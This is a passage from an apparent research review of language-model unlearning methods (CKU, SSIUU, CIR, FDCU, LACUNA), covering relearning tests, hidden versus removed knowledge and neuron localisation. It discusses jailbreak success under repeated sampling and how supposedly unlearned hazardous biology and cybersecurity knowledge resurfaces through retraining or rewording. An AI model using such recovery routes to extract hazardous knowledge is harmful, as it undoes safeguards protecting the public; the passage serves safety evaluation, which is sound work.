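The CKU paper lists 21 decoding settings but does not state how it combined their results. If a prompt counted as a failure when any setting produced a harmful answer, and all prompts were equally vulnerable, the fall from 92% to 71% would mean that the chance of a single answer being harmful fell from 11.3% to 5.7%. CKU would then have roughly halved that chance, a larger reduction than the headline figures suggest. But a user who can keep asking would still get a harmful answer to most of these requests.

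Chouldechova and colleagues reran the original attack on Llama 2 chat models to separate the two effects. The success rate of single answers stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, while the success rate for the best of 49 answers rose steadily with randomness. Much of the attack's strength thus comes from repetition. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect without a jailbreak. They gave Llama 2 each of 50 requests 100 times, and their judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

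### A fair test of the mask

To show that the mask helps, a study needs four versions of the same unlearning run, with the same layers and data. One has no mask. The other three each freeze 80% of the weights: a random 80%, the 80% with the highest scores, as in CKU, or the 80% with the lowest. The last version trains only the 20% with the highest scores, so it should damage retained ability the most if the scores correctly identify useful weights.

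*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) is a good model for this design, although it doesn't study language models. Every version in the study starts from the same trained model and uses the same learning rate, number of epochs and retain loss, so that only the mask differs. The study also includes a mask based on Fisher scores, so that its conclusion doesn't depend on one scoring rule. For CKU, a Fisher mask would be a useful fifth version, since in theory Fisher scores suit small weight changes better.

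A mask that slows unlearning can seem to preserve useful knowledge better than it does, so the researchers should save the model every ten updates. They could then compare the versions after the same number of updates and, more importantly, at the same loss on the forget set.

| Useful knowledge kept at equal forget loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| most with the highest-scored weights frozen, less with random, least with the lowest-scored | the scores find weights that matter |
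| the same with all three masks, less with none | training fewer weights helps, whichever they are |
| the same in all four versions | the choice of layers or the small steps protect the knowledge |
| more with random than with the highest-scored | the scores select the wrong weights to protect |

The main outcome should be useful knowledge, because the mask is meant to protect it. Half of the questions could come from standard benchmarks and half from harmless subjects close to the forget set, such as household chemicals, medicines, computer security and criminal law. Some should test skills that are rare in Alpaca, since CKU's scores may not protect them. Multiple-choice questions separate ignorance from refusal, and a smaller set of open questions would detect damaged writing and needless refusals.

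Detecting a small difference between two versions of a model takes many test questions. If the versions differ on 5% of the questions, a 2,000-question test gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point for the difference in their scores. Detecting a gap as small as CKU's 0.43 points would take roughly 10,000 questions.

To measure safety, AutoDAN is a better choice than the three fixed GCG strings if its search is rerun against each version. At a success rate near 13%, about 220 independent prompts could detect the same relative difference that takes 2,800 with GCG. A content judge such as JADES or StrongReject should sort the answers into refusals, harmful answers and useless ones. People who don't know which version produced each answer should then check the flagged answers and a sample of the rest, so that the judge's error rates can be reported for each version.

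Five seeds for each of the four versions would make 20 runs of about 130 updates each, which takes little compute. A new seed should change the order of the examples, the calibration sample and the random mask. One run is too few. Lanyon and colleagues applied gradient ascent to five copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained from a different seed, and the results for both forgetting and retained ability ranged from nearly the worst possible to nearly the best. Llama-2-7B-Chat was released from only one training seed, so the study should include a second model.

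Comparing model versions on the same prompts can make the analysis more precise. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) does this with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two models differ, and with intervals computed by repeatedly resampling the targets. For AdvExtent, the resampling should draw whole topics, so that three wordings of one request don't count as three independent results. According to the paper, resampling the answers of one trained model doesn't measure variation between seeds, so a study should report the two separately.

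Scores taken right after unlearning can still overstate how much knowledge a model has lost, because brief retraining sometimes restores it. All four versions should therefore go through the same relearning test before anyone compares how much they forgot.

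## Checking whether knowledge was removed or only hidden

An unlearned model can fail every question about a subject and still have the facts in its weights. Unlearning only has to make the right answer less probable, which it can do by weakening the neurons that produce the answer or by strengthening other neurons that cancel their effect. Later training can easily disturb that cancellation and bring the answer back, so a low score straight after unlearning does not show that the knowledge is gone.

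### How unlearning can hide a fact

In a toy model, two neurons contribute to the score of a correct answer. One stores the fact and adds a = 3, while the other adds b = 0. Both are equally active on the question, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to a and b, and gradient ascent lowers them at the same rate. Unlearning stops when the total score reaches 0. Later training on something else happens to halve b.

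| Free to change | a | b | Score after unlearning | Score after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| only the idle neuron | 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| only the fact neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models look equally unlearned at first. But half of the fact remains, hidden by a new suppressor, when both neurons can change, and all of it remains when the fact neuron is frozen.

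This is a problem for CKU, which freezes the weights that matter most for useful answers and usually trains the idle ones. If a harmful fact depends on weights that useful answers also need, CKU's mask creates the situation in the middle row. Freezing the idle neuron would remove the fact, but whatever else the fact neuron does would also be lost. The toy model suggests that protecting useful neurons makes hiding more likely. Real networks have many more ways to lower a score, so this needs to be tested experimentally.

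### Penalising new suppressors

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such suppressors by giving each neuron a signed attribution for an answer y to a question x:

A = h × ∂P(y|x)/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. If h is 2 and the gradient is −0.1, the attribution is −0.2, so the neuron makes the answer less likely. The paper uses "neuron" for any single value in the output of an attention or MLP matrix.

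Yang and colleagues used five common methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to make Llama-3.2-3B unlearn facts about celebrities. With most of them, negative influence on the forgotten answers grew more than positive influence shrank. They call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons."

Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

loss = unlearning loss + λ × Σ |A_now − A_previous|

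The sum covers the weights with negative attribution on the forget set, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save time, SSIUU computes A as a weight times its gradient. The penalty doesn't apply to positive attributions, so training can still lower them and weaken the neurons that support the answer. It compares each step with the previous one, not with the original model, so it slows the growth of suppressors but doesn't limit their size.

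The table shows accuracy on forgotten facts after three relearning tests. In two of them, the researchers retrained the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In the third, they retrained it on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples.

| Method | Accuracy on retained facts | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.2% | – | – | – |
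| Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient Difference | 81.0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 77.8% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 77.6% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 84.7% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that each unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every model starts this test at 0%. Each question has three options, so a model without the knowledge that picked answers at random after retraining would score about 33%. Gradient ascent, Gradient Difference and RMU score clearly above that after retraining on forgotten facts, which shows that knowledge survived. None of the Alpaca results is clearly above 33%. SSIUU's low scores show that its wrong answers were stable, which is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than it seems.

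A test on TOFU's fictional authors avoids this selection because it scores the wording of free-form answers. SSIUU reduced recovery compared with Gradient Difference and RMU but did not prevent it. After retraining on 10% of the forget set, overlap with the correct answers rose from 17.8% to 31.8% with SSIUU, from 19.3% to 45.4% with Gradient Difference and from 14.0% to 88.0% with RMU. The original model scored 90.4%.

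Yang and colleagues also converted the activity of intermediate layers into predictions and checked whether these favoured the right answer over a random wrong one. After Gradient Difference, the predictions from layers 18 to 27 favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time. Reversing them would give the right answer about 80% of the time, so the model still carried information about the answers. After SSIUU, the figure was close to the 50% expected by chance.

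The suppressors appeared mainly in the query and key matrices of the attention layers, which control how tokens exchange information. CKU trains only MLP weights, so it cannot build suppressors in those matrices directly. They might form in the MLP layers instead, or not at all.

### Taking common directions out of the update

CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) changes the update itself, so that unlearning affects less of what harmful and harmless facts share. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors:

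ΔW ∝ −g aᵀ

The vector a is the matrix's input, and g is the error signal at its output. CIR removes the parts of both that many texts share.

Suppose a harmful fact produces the input (3, 1) and a harmless one produces (3, 0). An ordinary update to one row of the weight matrix is proportional to (3, 1). It changes the row's output by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 on the harmful fact and by 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9 on the harmless one. Setting the update's first coordinate to zero, because both inputs share it, leaves (0, 1), which changes the outputs by 1 and 0. A step ten times as large then changes the output on the harmful fact by 10, as before, without changing the output on the harmless one.

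Sondej and Yang find the common directions statistically, because real inputs don't share a single coordinate. They compute the average input and the 24 directions in which inputs vary most, then subtract each input's components along all of them. They do the same for the error signals, using 36 directions. CIR applies this to the MLP layers and recomputes the directions after every pass through the forget set.

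The method also needs a suitable loss, because lowering the correct answer's score stopped the model from recalling that answer but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question. CIR instead reduces the overlap between each MLP layer's output on harmful text and the layer's original output on the same text. Another term in the loss keeps the model's activity on harmless text close to the original.

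Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed competing methods a 3% rise because none of them lowered accuracy by more than one point under the stricter limit. They then retrained the models on different facts from the same subject. After retraining, CIR's remaining drop in accuracy was 80 times the best competitor's in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity.

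These ratios are large partly because almost none of the competing methods' unlearning lasted. A lasting drop of 40 points would be 80 times a drop of half a point, and still 40 times a drop of one point. CIR also depends on training with harmless text. Without that training, accuracy after relearning was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

In a search over blocks of layers, CIR's unlearning best withstood relearning when applied to layers 6 to 12. Accuracy after relearning was 37.4% for that block and between 41.0% and 48.2% for the others. These layers overlap with CKU's layers 8 to 12, and the test measures knowledge rather than refusals. The result gives some support to unlearning in that part of a Llama model, though the models and methods differ.

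CIR requires clean examples of every fact it removes, and Sondej and Yang point out that fully covering hazardous biology and cybersecurity would take many more examples than they used. CIR also assumes that common directions are irrelevant to the target. This assumption is reasonable for individual facts, but less so for a tendency such as deception, which may depend on very common directions.

### Two brakes on each weight

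FDCU keeps the idea of a weight mask and adds a mask against suppressors. Li and colleagues start from an optimisation problem. They look for the update Δθ that raises the forget loss most, subject to two limits:

Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ε₁ and Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ε₂

F holds the Fisher scores on useful data, and H marks the weights whose signed score on the harmful answer is zero or negative, meaning that they did not promote it. The paper gives the solution as

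Δθ = (I + 2λ₁F + 2λ₂H)⁻¹ ∇L_forget

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how tightly the limits bind. The identity matrix I does not follow from the two limits alone. It requires a further penalty on the size of the whole update, without which any weight outside both limits could change without bound.

For a model with a billion weights, the matrix in brackets would have a billion rows and columns. Li and colleagues therefore keep only its diagonal, which ignores interactions between weights. Each weight's gradient then has its own multiplier, 1/(1 + αf + βh), which they split into two:

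M₁ = 1/(1 + αf) and M₂ = 1/(1 + βh)

Here f is the weight's normalised Fisher score, and h is 1 if the weight did not promote the harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The final settings are α = 50 and β = 20.

| f | h | Multiplier before the split | FDCU's multiplier, M₁ × M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
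| 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 |

The split makes a difference only when both masks apply to the same weight. FDCU then reduces that weight's update more than the original formula does. This error is fairly harmless because it only makes the update more conservative.

The sign rule works because unlearning moves one group of weights toward zero and the other away from it. For example, if raising either of two weights, 0.5 and −0.5, would make the harmful answer more probable, unlearning lowers both. The weight of 0.5 promotes the answer, and lowering it brings it closer to zero. The weight of −0.5 already suppresses the answer, and lowering it strengthens that suppression. FDCU allows the first change and slows the second.

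Li and colleagues describe this as a strict prohibition, but with β = 20 about 5% of the gradient still passes. The optimiser, which the paper does not name, could weaken the masks further because FDCU applies them before passing the gradient to it. If the optimiser is AdamW, the constant multiplier M₁ largely cancels out, as would any fixed soft mask on the gradient. M₂ would cancel less completely because FDCU recomputes it for each batch.

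The clearest test of knowledge used WMDP questions, before and after retraining on 20% of the forget set. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.6% | 52.4% | 35.4% | 59.6% | 59.3% |
| ELM | 32.2% | 41.2% | 27.2% | 38.5% | 61.6% |
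| SSIUU | 33.5% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 35.6% | 61.7% |
| CIR | 32.4% | 33.4% | 27.9% | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| FDCU | 31.9% | 32.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% | 62.8% |

ELM trains the model to answer as if it lacked the forbidden knowledge. ELM and FDCU had almost the same scores after unlearning, but relearning undid a good part of ELM's change. Relearning barely changed FDCU's scores on this model or on two Qwen models.

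FDCU's lead over CIR is tiny, however. After relearning, the two methods were within a point of each other on all three models and both subjects, and CIR was slightly ahead in one case. FDCU also used CIR's loss in this experiment, so the loss may account for much of the result and the masks may add little.

### What relearning did to CKU

Li and colleagues left CKU out of the WMDP test and compared it with FDCU only on harmful requests. In that comparison, both methods used CKU's gradient ascent objective. They measured refusals and had a judge model score harm from 1 to 5. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the retraining.

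| Model | Version | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | original | 62.9% | 54.8% | 2.67 | 2.74 |
| | CKU | 87.7% | 81.1% | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| | FDCU | 91.0% | 88.6% | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | original | 79.6% | 70.7% | 2.19 | 2.67 |
| | CKU | 93.5% | 80.3% | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| | FDCU | 93.9% | 91.7% | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Qwen-3-8B | original | 67.4% | 56.9% | 2.46 | 2.71 |
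| | CKU | 88.9% | 79.1% | 1.33 | 2.31 |
| | FDCU | 89.1% | 87.9% | 1.31 | 1.33 |

Li and colleagues' description of CKU's decline as a collapse is too strong for the refusal figures, because the untouched models also lost 8 to 11 points from the same retraining. CKU's lead over them grew slightly on both Qwen models but shrank from 13.9 points to 9.6 on Llama. CKU did worse on the harm scores for Qwen-3-8B, where its advantage fell from 1.13 to 0.40. FDCU held up better than CKU on every model and both measures.

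The paper is inconsistent about the retraining data, mentioning a subset of the forget set when it describes the experiment but harmless fine-tuning when it reports the results. The refusal count is also crude, since any answer containing "However" or "illegal" counts as a refusal. Neither measure distinguishes lost facts from refusals, so the paper does not test CKU's effect on the underlying knowledge.

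### Does freezing useful weights encourage hiding?

The nearest thing to a direct test is an experiment in which Li and colleagues removed FDCU's masks one at a time on Qwen2.5-3B.

| Masks | Refusals before retraining | Refusals after | Drop | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 91.0% | 88.6% | 2.4 | 58.3% |
| useful weights only | 90.5% | 81.2% | 9.3 | 58.5% |
| suppressors only | 84.7% | 83.4% | 1.3 | 55.7% |
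| random | 82.1% | 79.6% | 2.5 | 56.8% |

Protecting only useful weights gave the largest drop, as the toy model would predict. It also gave the best MMLU score, and after retraining the model still refused slightly more often than the one with a random mask. Unmasked gradient ascent did far worse, falling from 79.6% to 57.7%. A mask for useful weights therefore seems better than no mask but more fragile than one that also blocks suppressors. The evidence is limited to one small model and a count of refusals. FDCU also differs from CKU in that it slows weights rather than freezing them.

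A mask that prevents general damage could instead make unlearning more durable, since Sondej and Yang found that unlearning lasts when it does no such damage. CKU's small steps and few trainable layers may help in the same way.

To decide between these accounts, researchers would have to run CKU with and without its mask until both versions reach the same forget loss, then compare how many facts return after relearning. Comparing signed attributions before and after unlearning would show whether the mask had shifted the change towards suppressors.

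### Public models that still favour the right answer

Evidence of hiding now also comes from models that researchers did not train for their own papers. Shone and Dunlap studied publicly released models that other groups had unlearned on WMDP-Cyber and concluded that most methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese press account of the study, reports that some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual test, which asks a model to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

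The study found two main ways in which unlearning hid the answers. In some models, cybersecurity text triggered a disturbance that scrambled the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test produced this kind of disturbance. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, had similarly described RMU as adding a lot of "junk" to the model's internal activity on hazardous subjects.

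In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be outranked near the output. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or several hundred times with TAR. In a few models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again.

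CKU also uses gradient ascent, but it freezes the late layers, so it cannot retrain neurons near the output to block an answer. Changes in the few layers it trains could still affect those neurons indirectly or disrupt computation earlier in the network.

The companion study suggests what removal might involve. Shone and Dunlap traced 18 ordinary facts in a normal model and, according to 新智元, had to change between 44 and 273 neurons per fact to make the model lose 15 of them. When they disrupted the neurons linked to who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. A model that has lost a fact may well give a plausible wrong answer like this, but many of the unlearned models still preferred the right one.

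Nine of the 23 models kept no more than half of their right answers in first place. This does not prove they lost the knowledge, since scrambled activity could also upset the ranking.

### High scores for forgetting and recovered answers

Asking a question differently can be enough to reveal knowledge that a model's scores suggest is gone. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested four unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after teaching it about TOFU's invented authors. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the work in November. Another model wrote and revised prompts in eight styles for each of 40 questions about two authors. A judge model then scored how much of the reference answer each reply revealed.

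| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on the forget set resembles that of a model never trained on it, and 1 is the best score. In TOFU, it is the p-value of a statistical test. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two models, but a test with only 40 questions can easily miss one.

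The recovery figures also have problems. A reply counted as a success if the judge's score exceeded 0.2 out of 1. One person checked ten replies and agreed with the verdict on seven. Two of the three disagreements were plausible but wrong answers that the judge had counted as successes. The main comparison also lacks a model that never learned about these authors, although some answers are easy to guess. In the paper's leading example, the model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

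The true share of recovered facts is therefore probably lower than 73% to 84%, though it is hard to say by how much. The small gap to the model without unlearning is more informative, because lucky guesses and judging errors should raise the figures for both models.

Translating the questions into seven languages gave a very different result, with only 2.95% of replies counting as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Gupta and colleagues used plain translations as prompts and scored the replies by word overlap instead of with the judge. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in another script would score almost nothing, so the low overall rate is weak evidence of what the model still knew.

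### Checks before calling knowledge removed

According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting. A developer has to combine several imperfect checks, starting with those that take the least compute.

1. Rank the full text of the answers as well as the letters, using questions the model answered correctly before unlearning. If the right answer still comes first far more often than in a model that never learned the subject, the knowledge is still there. A low rank could mean removal, suppression or a broken model.

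2. Look for scores well below chance, which suggest that the model is avoiding the right answer. A score at chance is consistent with removal but does not prove it.

3. Vary the wording and the language, and read a sample of the answers. This shows whether forgetting extends beyond the phrasing used in training. When Sondej and Yang unlearned the capital of France in English, the effect on the same fact was 54% as strong in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. Native speakers or reference answers in each language are needed for a fair score.

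4. Run a relearning test on separate facts. Deeb and Roger introduced this design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A useful summary is

   share recovered = (relearned − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

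In the KUnBR study, this share is 91% for Gradient Difference and 26% for KUnBR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hazardous knowledge. A high share shows that the facts survived, but a low share doesn't show that they were removed, because a different retraining might still recover them.

5. Give a control model the same retraining. Some of the gain may come from learning how the test works. Among the WMDP-Cyber questions on which relearning raised accuracy, Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest. A model that never knew the facts would show how much such cues are worth.

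6. Fine-tune the model on harmless data, and test a version with its weights rounded to fewer bits. These checks show whether ordinary use could bring the knowledge back by accident. Alpaca may be too easy a choice for CKU, because the weights that CKU trains are the ones that scored low on Alpaca. Data from another source would be a fairer test.

7. Look inside the model. Signed attributions can reveal new suppressors, and intermediate layers may favour an answer that the output does not. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence by measuring leaked answers and internal traces together. A surviving trace is a reason for suspicion, but its absence may only mean that the developer looked in the wrong place.

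## Testing whether the located neurons are the right ones

CKU freezes the weights with the highest importance scores, on the assumption that useful knowledge depends on them. Comparing these weights with those another scoring method selects cannot confirm this assumption. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that such a comparison is circular. It measures how well two methods agree, and both could be wrong. For example, SNIP and Fisher scores both depend on gradients, so they could agree even if gradients were a poor guide to where knowledge is.

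Researchers have tried to avoid this circularity by comparing changes to the selected weights with changes made elsewhere, and by training knowledge into weights chosen beforehand. CKU's comparison with random selection came down to four prompts, so the useful evidence comes from other methods.

### Editing facts away from where they seem to be

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied model editing, which replaces a fact with a different one. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly, and located each one by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the model's representation of a name, which makes the right answer much less likely. It then restores the original activity in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

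tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

In one example, noise on the words "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.54.

The researchers then used ROME, a method that edits the down matrix of one MLP layer, to make the model give false answers. If a fact's location mattered, edits should have worked best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Over nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

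ROME left little variation to explain, because it succeeded 99% of the time at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But tracing was no more useful with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, the goal closest to unlearning. Layer choice alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average across these tests, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

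Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. This weakens a common way of checking that the right neurons were located. Dai and colleagues, for instance, supported their claims about knowledge neurons by suppressing and amplifying those neurons. If changing the neurons changes the answer, they affect it, but a change somewhere else might have worked just as well.

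### Unlearning in the right neurons and in random ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the same idea on unlearning. They used NPO to make two chat models forget 10% of TOFU's questions, changing only the down columns of 10% of the MLP neurons, which they chose at random or with one of three methods. Activations selects the neurons that contribute most to the layer's output on the forget set. MemFlex selects those with large forget gradients that point in a different direction from the retain gradients, and WAGLE combines both gradients with the weights' values.

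The table shows two measures, and higher is better for both. The trade-off score is the area under a curve of retained against forgotten text. Forget quality is the TOFU measure from the previous section, taken once general ability has fallen to 95% of its original level. Its values are negative, so they are probably logarithms of the p-value, which would make zero the best score.

| Neurons changed | Llama-3.1-8B, trade-off | Llama-3.1-8B, forget quality | OLMo2-7B, trade-off | OLMo2-7B, forget quality |
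|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best in every column, though its lead over WAGLE in the first column is within the noise. Lee and colleagues also ran WAGLE in its original form, which selects individual weights and trains the top 80% of them. Random selection did slightly better than this version too.

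These methods may simply have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, the researchers planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, using all its weights.
2. They picked 10% of the neurons at random and trained the forget set into those neurons' down columns alone.
3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either the same columns or an equal number of others.

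They repeated this with four unlearning objectives and five seeds on both models. The right neurons did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and random neurons in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. With NPO on Llama, for example, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the right neurons and 0.625 for random ones. Random neurons did about as well even when the researchers trained each MLP layer to copy the output of a model that had never seen the forget set.

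The result shows that a model can stop giving an answer without any change to the neurons that store it. Because none of these measures involves retraining, they don't establish that the answer is gone. In the toy model of the previous section, changing only the idle neuron lowered the answer's score to zero without changing the stored fact. Forgetting was also incomplete in all of these runs. The best average forget quality was −8.56, so the test could still easily distinguish the unlearned model from one that had never seen the data.

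### Targeting the layers that look facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did use retraining and found that location made a large difference. They distinguish MLP layers that look up a fact about a name, such as an athlete's sport, from later parts of the model that extract the fact and turn it into an answer. In their tests, causal tracing and similar methods mostly led to changes in the later parts, which could block one way of getting the answer out while leaving the fact accessible in other ways.

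To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activity, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then taught Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, and retrained the models on the right sports for half of those athletes. For the other half, retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information when causal tracing determined where to edit, but only about 20% when the edits targeted the lookup layers. Edits to the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

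Guo and colleagues trained the same number of parameters whether they targeted the lookup layers, used causal tracing or selected at random, so changing fewer weights does not explain the result. Their finding is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, who tested causal tracing and found it unhelpful.

The advantage did not appear everywhere. For example, when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, most choices of layers worked about equally well. Relearning tests showed a clear difference between the methods in only one task, because in the others the facts came back too easily or hardly at all, whichever layers the researchers had trained. Probes also showed that edited models no longer represented the original sport, but this test is partly circular because the researchers had also used probes to select the lookup layers for this task. The relearning and multiple-choice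 results avoid this problem, but they concern whole layers that the researchers chose by hand, so they give little support to an automatic score for single weights.

### LACUNA: personal data in known weights

LACUNA, released in July 2026, is a set of models and tests for measuring whether unlearning changes the weights that store the targeted knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in 1.4 billion tokens about invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers about them. The personal details included email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers.

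They divided 1,200 of these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the maskable weights, which are all weights outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. A gradient mask let text about a group update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update every weight. With 1% or 2% per group, the models memorised too little to be useful. At 5%, they learned many of the details and kept most of their general ability.

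Three groups supply the forget set and the other three the retain set, so each set occupies its own known 15% of the maskable weights. The tests use only people whose details the model had learned.

LACUNA scores each weight by how much unlearning changed it. Precision is the chance that a random weight from the forget groups' 15% scores higher than a random weight from outside. Suppose two weights inside changed by 0.5 and 0.3, and two outside changed by 0.4 and 0.1. The inside weight changed more in three of the four inside-outside pairs, so precision is 0.75. A method that ignores location has a precision of 0.5, and a perfect one has a precision of 1.

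A weight's score can measure the size of its change, whether unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the data, or how the change compares with the same method's effect on a model trained without masks. Boglioni and colleagues report the highest precision from any suitable score, which favours the method under test.

The researchers compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which applies plain Gradient Difference to the true weights only. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, is a general training method that does not try to locate knowledge in the model. AlphaEdit rewrites the down matrices of a few MLP layers, and MemFlex selects parts of the model by their gradients. The table shows results for email addresses.

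| Model | Method | Correct tokens, forget set | Correct tokens, retain set | Change in MMLU, points | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | 0.915 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
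| 7B | SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

None of the existing methods scored above 0.516 on any type of detail. On the larger model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad's forgetting even though its precision was no better than chance, so the usual output tests would not have revealed the difference in precision. But MemFlex did weaken the retained answers. The 7B model still picked the right tokens, but the probability it gave to complete retained answers fell to nearly zero, compared with 99.9% under OracleGrad. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail.

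The researchers then checked whether the data would resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details and asked it about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times, counting a person as leaked if the right detail appeared even once. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. But SimNPO prevented leaks of phone and licence numbers as well as OracleGrad did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model. The data therefore did not always return when precision was low.

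OracleGrad has high precision by design because it can change only the right weights. Its good results show that simple gradient unlearning can work when a developer knows where the data is, but not how much of the benefit comes from knowing the location, because OracleGrad also uses a different loss from SimNPO. Running Gradient Difference on a random 15% of the weights would separate the two effects, but LACUNA does not include this control. Lee and colleagues did include a random control but, unlike LACUNA, did not test relearning.

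### What LACUNA can test in CKU

A personal detail such as a phone number is an isolated string that the model can lose without losing much else, whereas hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. LACUNA also makes the separation easier by always using different types of detail in the forget and retain sets, such as email addresses in one and licence numbers in the other. In preliminary tests, some methods worked poorly when both sets used the same type.

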